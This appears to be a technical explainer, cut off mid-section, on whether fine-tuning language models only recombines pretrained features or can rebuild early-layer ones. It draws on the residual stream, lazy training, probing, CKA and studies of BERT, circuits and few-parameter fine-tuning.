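# Does fine-tuning only recombine a language model's existing features, or can it rebuild the lower-level ones?

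## Features, layers and the two ways a model can adapt

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. For language models, that earlier stage is called pretraining. The network learns to predict text, and can then continue almost any passage plausibly. Fine-tuning adjusts the same network for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions, following instructions or sorting film reviews into good and bad. Both stages change the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it computes.

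Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning changes. Some think it mostly changes how a model uses what it can already detect in a text, chiefly in the layers near the output. Others think it can also teach the model to detect new things, and can rewrite the layers near the input. A third view is that the outcome depends on the starting weights, the task and how the model is trained.

### The residual stream and its features

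Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, so the vector is a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. With h(0) for a token's starting vector and h(k) for the vector after layer k,

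h(k) = h(k−1) + attention(k) + MLP(k),

and so h(k) equals h(0) plus everything that layers 1 to k have added. The two added terms come from the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time, transforming what it finds there and often supplying remembered facts. Early layers are those nearest the input and upper layers those nearest the output. After the last layer a final map, the readout, converts the vector into a score for every possible next token or, in a classifier, for every class.

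A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as a word being plural or a review being hostile. The representation is usually a direction, meaning a vector v whose dot product with the layer's activation vector h is large when the property is present and small when it is absent. Later layers can detect the property by computing the same product. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects this idea to older work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender. It also lists exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

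In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition, requiring that a feature's activation predict the concept and that raising or suppressing it change what the model does. The causal requirement matters because a vector can contain information that no later layer uses.

### What training does to the weights

Pretraining starts from random weights and produces the base model. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many fine-tuning experiments, learned by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another. GPT-type models learn by predicting the next token. Both use gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

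Supervised fine-tuning continues the training procedure on examples of the desired output. In a typical case, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, train BERT to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. They feed its last-layer vector into an added output layer and train on some 433,000 labelled sentence pairs. Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers. The network generates its own, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and the gradient step makes the highly rated answers more probable. By default both methods update every weight in the network, including those in the early layers, so which layers change most has to be measured.

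LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns an addition to it, the product B·A of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, and the update can alter the layer's output along at most eight directions. This limits the rank of the change, but an engineer can attach LoRA to a layer at any depth.

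### Where the contrast came from

The contrast between reusable early layers and task-specific later ones comes from image recognition. Networks trained on different image tasks tend to develop similar first layers, which detect simple striped patterns and blobs of colour, while the last layer depends on the classes the network has to tell apart. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) looked for where layers change from general to task-specific. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, added new randomly initialised layers on top and trained those on B. The copied layers counted as general if the hybrid did as well as a network trained entirely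 on B.

Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy dipped at layer three and fell more clearly from layer four on. Part of this fall was unrelated to A, because accuracy also dropped when the researchers repeated the operation with B's own layers as a control, most of all at layers four and five. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers could not recover that fit. Specialisation to the old classes accounted for most of the loss only at layers six and seven. The loss was also larger when the two tasks were less alike. By the last copied layer, accuracy had dropped 25% when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, compared with 8% for the random split.

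Because the copied layers were frozen, these results measure how well old features work for a new task. They don't show whether the features would have changed if they had been trained further. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train, the networks outperformed those trained on B alone by 1.6% on average.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, based a method for fine-tuning language models on the picture. They worried that fine-tuning on a small dataset would erase what the model had learned in pretraining. So they trained the last layer by itself for one pass through the data, then the last two, and so on downwards (gradual unfreezing). They also divided the learning rate by 2.6 for each layer closer to the input. The full method beat the best earlier results on most of the six classification tasks they tried.

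Their tests of the separate techniques give less support to the top-down idea. On TREC-6, a set of about 5,500 questions to sort by type, training only the last layer left an error of 16.09%. Training all the layers at once reduced it to 6.86%, the same as gradual unfreezing without the other techniques. A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, found that gradual unfreezing saved some time but made results slightly worse across all its tasks. The top-down assumption still influences practice, however. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) lists freezing the lower layers and placing LoRA modules late in the network among common current practices.

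### Three targets for a small network

Learning a new feature is different from changing an early layer, as a small example shows. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. After pretraining, the first layer outputs x1 and x2 but drops x3.

Suppose the new task is to produce 2·x1 − x2. Both x1 and x2 are already available, so a readout with weights 2 and −1 gives the exact answer without any change to the layers below the readout.

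Now let the target be x1·x2, which is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ. A linear readout a·x1 + b·x2 + c has a mean squared error of 1 + a² + b² + c² on this target, so its lowest possible error is 1, which it reaches by always outputting 0. But an upper layer between the first layer and the readout can compute the target, because x1·x2 = |x1 + x2| − 1. The sum x1 + x2 is 2 or −2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, and two ordinary neurons are enough to compute its absolute value. The network gains a new feature this way without any change to its first layer.

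Fitting a target equal to x3, however, requires changing the first layer. Otherwise, the upper layers can only compute some function g of x1 and x2, which carry no information about x3. The error is then 1 plus the average of g², which is at least 1 no matter how many layers or examples one adds.

Fitting 2·x1 − x2 is an example of recombination, which changes when, how strongly and in what combination a model uses the features it already has. Rebuilding changes what the early layers extract from the input, or adds features the base model did not compute. Fitting x3 and fitting x1·x2 both count as rebuilding under this definition. But two people can agree on every fact about a fine-tuned model and still disagree about whether it has rebuilt anything, because a feature like x1·x2 is both new to the network and a combination of older features. Any new upper-layer feature must be such a combination,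 since an upper layer has nothing else to work with. The lower layers have to change only when they do not pass on information the task needs, provided the upper layers are large enough to do the combining.

"Combination" has to be read broadly here. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the example of the name Michael Jordan. An attention head carries a "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan", where the MLP writes a direction that represents basketball. That direction is a function of two earlier features, but the link between the man and the sport is stored in the MLP's weights and can't be derived from the two names.

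Transformers lose information less often than the x3 example might suggest, because their layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If the small network had a residual stream, all three inputs would reach the top, and the readout could learn to fit x3. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a layer actively deletes it. They did see hints of deletion, as some neurons and attention heads appear to read a component and write back its negative, perhaps because the stream has limited room. By their estimate, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. A token's information also stays at its own position until attention carries it elsewhere. And a feature may need more steps of computation than the upper layers can supply, so the computation has to begin lower down even though the stream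 still holds all the information it needs.

### Cannot, usually does not, need not

The claim that fine-tuning only recombines existing features can mean that it cannot rebuild lower-level ones, that it usually does not, or that it does not need to. Testing each of these claims requires different evidence.

The claim that fine-tuning "cannot" rebuild lower-level features is false for gradient descent in general, because the small network is a counterexample. If the readout starts with weights 2 and −1, the gradient on the first-layer weights from x3 is not zero, so the first step of training on the target x3 lets a little of x3 through. If the readout started at zero, that gradient would vanish and training would stall, which suggests that the starting point can matter a lot. A defensible version of the claim has to be about realistic models, datasets and learning rates.

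The claim that fine-tuning usually does not rebuild lower-level features is about frequency, and the evidence for it comes from measuring many runs. For example, Billa found that representations changed more in layers closer to the output in 189 of 190 runs. This result does not show what other training could do, and the early layers may still have changed, though less.

To say that early layers need not change is to say that their existing features are sufficient for the new task. The test is to freeze those layers and measure how much performance drops, as Yosinski and colleagues did with image models. The result can differ from what happens in ordinary training. Gradient descent may change early weights when changing only the upper ones would have worked just as well. It may also leave them nearly unchanged when the task required a change, so that the model only partly learns the task.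 A finding that early layers hardly changed is therefore weak evidence that their features were good enough.

### When the weights barely move

The idea that fine-tuning works with fixed materials has an exact form. Write f(x; w0) for the model's output on input x with the pretrained weights w0, and Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For a small enough Δ,

f(x; w0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; w0) + ∇f(x; w0)·Δ.

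The gradient ∇f(x; w0) gives, for every weight, how much the output on x would change if that weight moved a little. It depends on the input and the old weights but not on Δ, so the right-hand side is a linear model. Its features are the entries of the gradient, which are set before fine-tuning begins, and its coefficients are the entries of Δ. If the approximation holds throughout training, the training is in the fixed-feature, or lazy, regime. If it fails because the gradient changes during training, the features are adapting to the task, and the training is in the feature-learning, or rich, regime.

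*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines training as lazy when the loss falls a great deal while the gradient of the output changes very little in relative terms. The paper proves that multiplying the output by a large constant is enough to make training lazy in almost any model whose output starts near zero, because tiny changes to the weights can then fit the data. Standard image networks lost accuracy as they were pushed into the lazy regime, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning. However, those networks started from random weights, while a base model starts with features that are already good, so applying this conclusion to fine-tuning would require further evidence.

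A model with "fixed features" can still change its early layers. In the small network described earlier, a readout with weights 2 and −1 sits directly on top of the first layer. Changing a single first-layer weight from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.1·x3 to the output, and the expansion predicts this exactly. The input x3 was already among the gradient's entries, although it was absent from the first layer's activations. With a readout weight of 200 instead of 2, a first-layer weight of 0.005 would add the whole of x3. So a model can stay in the lazy regime while its first layer starts using an input it had ignored. The linearised version of this network cannot produce the product x1·x2, however, because every entry of its gradient is a multiple of a single input. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) makes a related objection to the usual account of very wide networks, arguing that one can define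 features in the lazy regime that do evolve during training.

In practice, the fine-tuning of language models is sometimes lazy and sometimes not. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that linear behaviour does not always appear. They show that penalizing distance from the base weights can induce it, though too heavy a penalty may reduce the model's performance on the task.

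### Probes and similarity measures

Researchers can't read a model's features directly from its weights, so they use indirect tools such as probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information they carry. Its score means little without a baseline. For example, the probe that Merchant and colleagues used to label parts of speech scored 97.5 out of 100 on the pretrained BERT and about 84 on a BERT with random weights. Even a good score doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

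The results also depend on the form of the probe. On the first layer of the small network, a linear probe cannot recover x1·x2 at all, while a probe with one hidden layer recovers it perfectly. Neither probe recovers x3. Lee and colleagues describe a similar, real case in a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes were right 62 to 75% of the time when classifying stones as black or white, but 99% of the time when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

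CKA and Procrustes distance measure how far a whole layer has moved. Run the same inputs through the base model and the fine-tuned one, and collect the activations of some layer in two matrices, X and Y, with one row for each input and the mean of each column subtracted. CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the pattern of similarities among the inputs in X with the pattern in Y:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

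where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means nothing in common. For Procrustes distance one scales both matrices to unit size, rotates Y (reflections count too) until it fits X as closely as possible, and takes the distance that remains, which lies between 0 and √2. Neither measure registers a pure rotation. That is as it should be, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave as before.

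CKA and Procrustes distance measure how much a layer has changed, but not what kind of change it was. If the first layer of the small network swaps x2 for x3, CKA falls to 0.5 and the Procrustes distance is 1. If the layer only doubles x1, which adds no information, CKA still falls to about 0.86 and the distance is about 0.32. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that an experimenter can push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes. For that reason, Billa reports both measures and checks that they agree. To tell which individual features are old and which are new, researchers use sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, which are designed to split activations into separate features.

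## The case that fine-tuning recombines what is already there

A language model needs features for grammar, topic, tone, arithmetic and much else to predict the next word across the terabytes of text used in pretraining. Fine-tuning then adds a comparatively tiny set of examples. According to the recombination view, a new task seldom requires a feature that the base model lacks, and gradient descent can lower the error fastest by changing which existing features affect the output, and how strongly.

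The best-known form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who turned a base model into a strong instruction-follower with only 1,000 examples. The experimental evidence is older than the name, and much of it comes from BERT.

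### What fine-tuning did to BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on three tasks. The first was MNLI, the set of sentence pairs described earlier. The second was SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The third was dependency parsing, in which the model identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

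They first probed the models for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, names and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Fine-tuning never lowered a probe's score by more than 2.9 points, whereas replacing BERT's weights with random ones lowered the scores by 6 to 41 points. The fine-tuned models had kept nearly all of this information, including syntax that such models often ignore when they answer, according to earlier error analyses.

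The next test was representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among inputs (here 5,000 tokens) in two models. It scores the match as a correlation. The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task, but changes in the higher layers varied by task. The MNLI model still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base model in its second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the base model up to layer 7, after which the similarity fell steeply. The parser's similarity began to fall at layer 4 or 5.

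To see how many layers needed to change, Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers and trained the rest. Accuracy on MNLI did not fall significantly until the freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD it fell once three or fewer layers could train, and parsing got worse with even fewer layers frozen. They concluded that fine-tuning, at least as it was then practised, is "a conservative process".

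The probes support this conclusion less than they seem to, because they looked for and found eight old properties but could not have detected a newly built feature. The freezing test is better evidence, but its result depends on the task. Parsing is hard to reconcile with the recombination view. Earlier work had recovered a good deal of syntax from a frozen BERT, so the necessary features seemed to be there already, yet the best parser needed changes in the lower half of the network. A probe for syntactic structure also improved from layer 5 on. MNLI may simply be undemanding, since BERT cut down to its first three layers and then fine-tuned performed comparably to the whole model.

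Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied how fine-tuning changes the arrangement of vectors within a layer. They fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes on five labelling tasks and grouped each layer's vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each containing examples of a single label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can tell the labels apart.

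In the 12-layer BERT, the labels of four of the tasks were already separable in this way before fine-tuning. Training still pushed the clusters apart, which leaves more room for a classifier's boundary. The clusters largely kept their arrangement, and the distances between pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5, even in the upper layers. In the lower layers the clusters shifted only a little, most of them in the same few directions. This is what one would expect if training kept the old features and spaced the labels further apart, although a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the distances.

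The smallest model, a two-layer BERT, supports this view less well. The 46 kinds of grammatical relation formed 653 clusters before fine-tuning and 46 afterwards, so a linear classifier could now separate labels that none could separate before. This resembles the product x1·x2 in the small network. A nonlinear probe was right 86.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 89.0% afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore created new directions, but most of the information they expressed was already in the model.

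Fine-tuning could also make information harder to extract. When Zhou and Srikumar trained the 12-layer model to tag parts of speech, a task that gives all prepositions the same label, a probe's score for identifying what each preposition means fell from 87.8% to 83.2%.

### Wrappers around an intact capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied what fine-tuning adds to a model if the old information survives. They used small transformers whose abilities they had chosen themselves. They built some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer's weights. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, each preceded by tokens that specify a task, such as counting how often the letter a occurs. They define a model as having a capability if a linear layer trained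 on one of its intermediate layers can produce the right answers.

In the main experiment, the model learned to count a's in pretraining, and Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count b's. They could plant a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by giving every string one more b than a. A model could then get every training example right by counting the a's and adding one, but this fails on ordinary strings. They call this kind of small transformation on top of an unchanged capability a wrapper. They also varied the share of pretraining counting examples that involved counting b's (0.1%, 10% or 30%), and fine-tuned at either a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate.

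When the data contained the shortcut and pretraining included very little b-counting, the model's accuracy at counting a's collapsed after fine-tuning. But in models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, deleting the 5 to 15 neurons whose removal most helped the old task let the model count a's again and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could also often still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. In the compiled models, the attention heads kept attending to the a's after training on b's at the lower rate.

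Another test was to fine-tune the models to count a's again and see how fast the old skill returned. A comparison model, pretrained on b's and then taught to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. Models that had seen plenty of b-counting in pretraining needed far fewer steps, between 100 and 1,000. Those that had seen almost none needed about 3,000, a fairly modest reduction.

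Jain and colleagues then ran a test closer to ordinary language, using models trained on a dataset called TinyStories to write simple English stories to instructions. They fine-tuned the models to stop producing plot twists, then trained them to produce twists again. After one of the removal methods, 12% of stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56%, against 31% for the control, and 300 steps raised it to 69%, against 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had overtaken it, 81% to 75%. The faster early recovery suggests that some of the original ability to write twists survived the removal. Safety training may also be a wrapper, in which case fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove it.

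These experiments are strong evidence that a model can keep an ability it no longer shows in its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning built anything new. Adding x1·x2 to the small network leaves x1 and x2 as readable as before, so finding an old feature intact doesn't rule out new ones. Some models in this study did learn a new skill. When the shortcut held in only part of the training data and the learning rate was higher, even models that had seen hardly any b-counting in pretraining learned to count b's, an ability Jain and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning. In the compiled models, fine-tuning at the higher rate without a shortcut also changed what the attention heads attended to. Fine-tuning produced a wrapper when the data allowed an easy one and the learning rate was low.

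### The same circuit before and after

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a separate group (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in a full-sized language model. They gave Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of these correctly, compared with 14% for guessing among the boxes. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, scored 82%, even though arithmetic has no obvious connection to boxes.

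To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran Llama-7B on a prompt and on a scrambled version with other boxes and objects. They copied activations from the scrambled run into the original along one path at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They identified 72 attention heads this way. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still reached the full 66%.

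The heads form a chain. One group gathers information about the layout of the text around an earlier mention of the box. A second uses it to detect the position of the right object, and a third carries that position to the end of the prompt. The last group, the value fetchers, attends to that position and retrieves the object. Most of the chain passes along a position in the text rather than the name of the box or the object.

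Prakash and colleagues then kept the same selection of 72 heads, without adjusting it, in the fine-tuned models. The heads reached 65% in Vicuna, 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, which is 88% to 97% of each complete model's score. Each group of heads also did the same job as before fine-tuning.

To find the source of the improvement, they ran Llama and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's performance to that of the arithmetic models. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position helped less. The swap worked even though Llama's remaining layers had never trained with the imported activations, so the two models must still represent this information in much the same way.

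The 88% figure somewhat overstates the old circuit's role, because its 72 heads account for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained over Llama. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original one, and they write that fine-tuning "is inserting additional components". The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the mechanism stayed the same but involved more of the network.

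The swap also used heads from these larger circuits. A head's output depends on everything below it, so copying it shows where an improvement becomes available but not which weights produced it. If fine-tuning had sharpened how an early layer represents the objects, copying the value fetchers' outputs into Llama would still have transferred the benefit. The MLP layers could contain undetected changes of this sort, because Prakash and colleagues counted them as part of the circuit in every model but did not analyse them. They also note that they studied a single task and three fine-tuned models.

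More recently, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and they often backtrack by writing "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from it. They fed both models the same reasoning texts. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the average layer-10 activation 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracting the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

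Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack more. Adding either that direction or the reasoning model's own direction to the base model did not have this effect. The direction doesn't simply raise the score of the word "Wait", which would have been a trivial explanation. So the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and fine-tuning apparently gave later layers a new way of responding to it.

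Ward and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof, and that seems right. The direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without it. They don't know what the direction represents. Random noise also affected how often the model wrote "Wait", though clearly less than the direction did. Even on the reading most favorable to recombination, only the input to the mechanism was already in the base model. It lacked the part of the network that turns this signal into backtracking, and whether building that part counts as recombination depends on how much new computation it took. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) goes further toward the recombination view. It reports that adding vectors to a base model's activations can steer it along several categories of reasoning, and interprets reasoning training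 as mainly teaching the model when to use each one.

### Adaptation with a handful of parameters

If fine-tuning only has to select among existing features, it should need to adjust very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by training randomly chosen parameters, leaving the rest fixed, and measuring how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across task formats, model sizes and model families, and for reasoning models.

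A logistic curve fits the relationship. With the number of trained parameters n on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

R(n) = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n)^k),

where R is the share of the gap recovered, n₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose that 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then k is about 0.64, and the curve gives 19% for 10 parameters and 81% for 1,000. Each tenfold increase multiplies the ratio of recovered to unrecovered performance by the same factor, here about 4.4. As an explanation, the paper proposes a simplified picture in which each trained parameter encodes some of the information needed to get at knowledge the model already has. The curve by itself is weak support for this, since many quantities that start near zero and level off at a maximum trace out an S of roughly this shape.

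Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number down much further for one kind of task. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix W into its main directions by singular value decomposition, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, and trains only a short list of numbers v₁, v₂, …:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

The P's are small, fixed random matrices, and many weight matrices can share the same v's. The update can therefore only mix directions that are already prominent in W, which is about as close to pure recombination as a weight change can get.

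Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) raised its score from 76% to 91%, and with 120 parameters it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%, respectively. They suggest that worked examples force a model to absorb many irrelevant details, while a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning's score.

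How impressive this is depends on the benchmark. In a second series of runs with a different training setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, and training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points. Much of the original jump may therefore have come from answering in the right format. The gain was larger on harder problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

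Morris and colleagues theorise that the model already stores the necessary knowledge and only has to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. They add that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance. All the tasks were mathematical, and these models had all already been through instruction tuning or other specialised training, so the result concerns a late adjustment to an already well-adapted model.

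When fine-tuning changes only a few parameters, that is strong evidence that the model already had most of the skill, but rather weak evidence about which features changed. A few bytes hold too little information to specify how to do algebra, so nearly all of what the model needs for that must have been in its weights beforehand. Even so, a small update can change the features themselves. In the small network, changing one first-layer weight lets x3 through. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters likewise act on matrices at every depth of the network, including the earliest, and a slight shift in an early layer can have large effects in later ones.

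### How much does fine-tuning add?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this point about information into a definition of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They call their measure task complexity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, it is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

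The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of LoRA weights, all of which count towards its length. Standard software libraries do not count. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

Some of these programs are very short. Without them, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. Another, of 3,992 bits, raised a smaller Olmo3's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Most of the very shortest programs were prompts. Their gains were modest, but they are the cleanest evidence for the recombination view because a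 prompt doesn't change any weights, so any improvement comes from features the model already had.

This argument doesn't apply to the programs that contain training examples. A short program of this kind can still run ordinary fine-tuning on every weight in the network, because its length counts the bits in the examples, regardless of how much training on them changes the early layers.

Critics have also pointed out that performance often keeps improving well past the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the last few points of accuracy may require far more information than the first. Their results support this. With a base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for models that had already been through post-training,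 the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. But post-training had raised the best score SmolLM3 could reach from 58.4% to 82.8%. Selection alone doesn't obviously explain this increase, although part of it may come from GSM8K's training problems, which were included in the post-training data.

Chen and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025, when they found that training only the readout was not enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues confirm the finding but see no reason why superficial changes must be linear. Their reply is fair if the question is about information, but for the question of features, Chen's result rules out the simplest version of recombination, in which the top layer already contains everything the task needs and only the readout has to change. The adjustment has to happen inside the network, where it is much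 harder to tell whether fine-tuning has selected an old feature or computed a new one.

The choice of tasks also favours the recombination view, whatever fine-tuning might do on other tasks. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B could already track boxes 66% of the time, Qwen could solve most of the maths problems, and the 12-layer BERT separated most of the labels it was to learn. Choosing tasks with a low starting score isn't enough to remove this bias, because a base model may score badly on something it could do with the right prompt.

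Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way of telling the two situations apart. Feed the training examples to the model one at a time, and note how badly it predicts each answer before it trains on that answer. Subtract the error that the finished model makes on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ].

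Here ℓ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on fresh data. The sum estimates how many bits of generally useful information training added to the weights. Suppose the final loss is 0.1 bits per answer. A model that stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops to 0.1 has absorbed 9 bits. A model that averages 0.6 bits over a thousand examples before reaching 0.1 has absorbed 500. The first pattern suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had, while the second suggests that training taught the ability.

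*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, among other tasks. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. This supports the recombination view where that knowledge exists, but it also means that fine-tuning can teach a model that lacks the knowledge, using much more information.

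Even so, the measure does not track changes in features. Donoway and colleagues specify in a footnote that they mean predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information". A model could absorb 9 bits by changing its first layer, or 500 bits of new facts through its upper MLPs without changing its first layer at all.

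## The case that fine-tuning can build new features and rewrite early layers

Gradient descent can change any layer of a model, including the first, if that lowers the error. Supporters of the rebuilding view can accept that most fine-tuned models keep most of their old features, and attribute this to the tasks. If a base model can already track boxes or solve school maths problems, learning anything new about its input would do little to lower the error. On this view, fine-tuning builds new features and changes early layers when the old features are not good enough for the task.

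To test whether fine-tuning can build new features or rewrite early layers, researchers need tasks for which a model's existing features are clearly inadequate. They can construct an artificial task, so that they know exactly which feature is missing. They can also change the form of the input, so that the first layers receive something that wasn't in the pretraining data.

### A spare neuron that finds the missing feature

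Boursier and Flammarion (2026) give the clearest proof that fine-tuning can add a feature, in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Earlier theory mostly covered linear networks or the lazy regime, which assumes that features stay fixed.

In their setting, an input x is a list of d numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The correct answer is

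y = ReLU(u₁·x) + … + ReLU(uₘ·x) + ReLU(v·x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The m directions u₁ to uₘ are the features that mattered in pretraining, and v is a new one that matters only in the fine-tuning task. The network has one hidden layer of m + 1 neurons and an output layer that adds them up:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x) + b·ReLU(s·x).

The first m neurons start exactly at u₁ to uₘ, as if pretraining had succeeded perfectly. The last neuron, s, is a spare that points in a random direction and has a tiny length α. Boursier and Flammarion consider such spares a natural product of pretraining, because a large network has more neurons than it needs and training tends to shrink the unused ones.

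The new feature v plays the same role here as x3 did in the small network, so the weight vector of some neuron in the first layer has to turn towards v.

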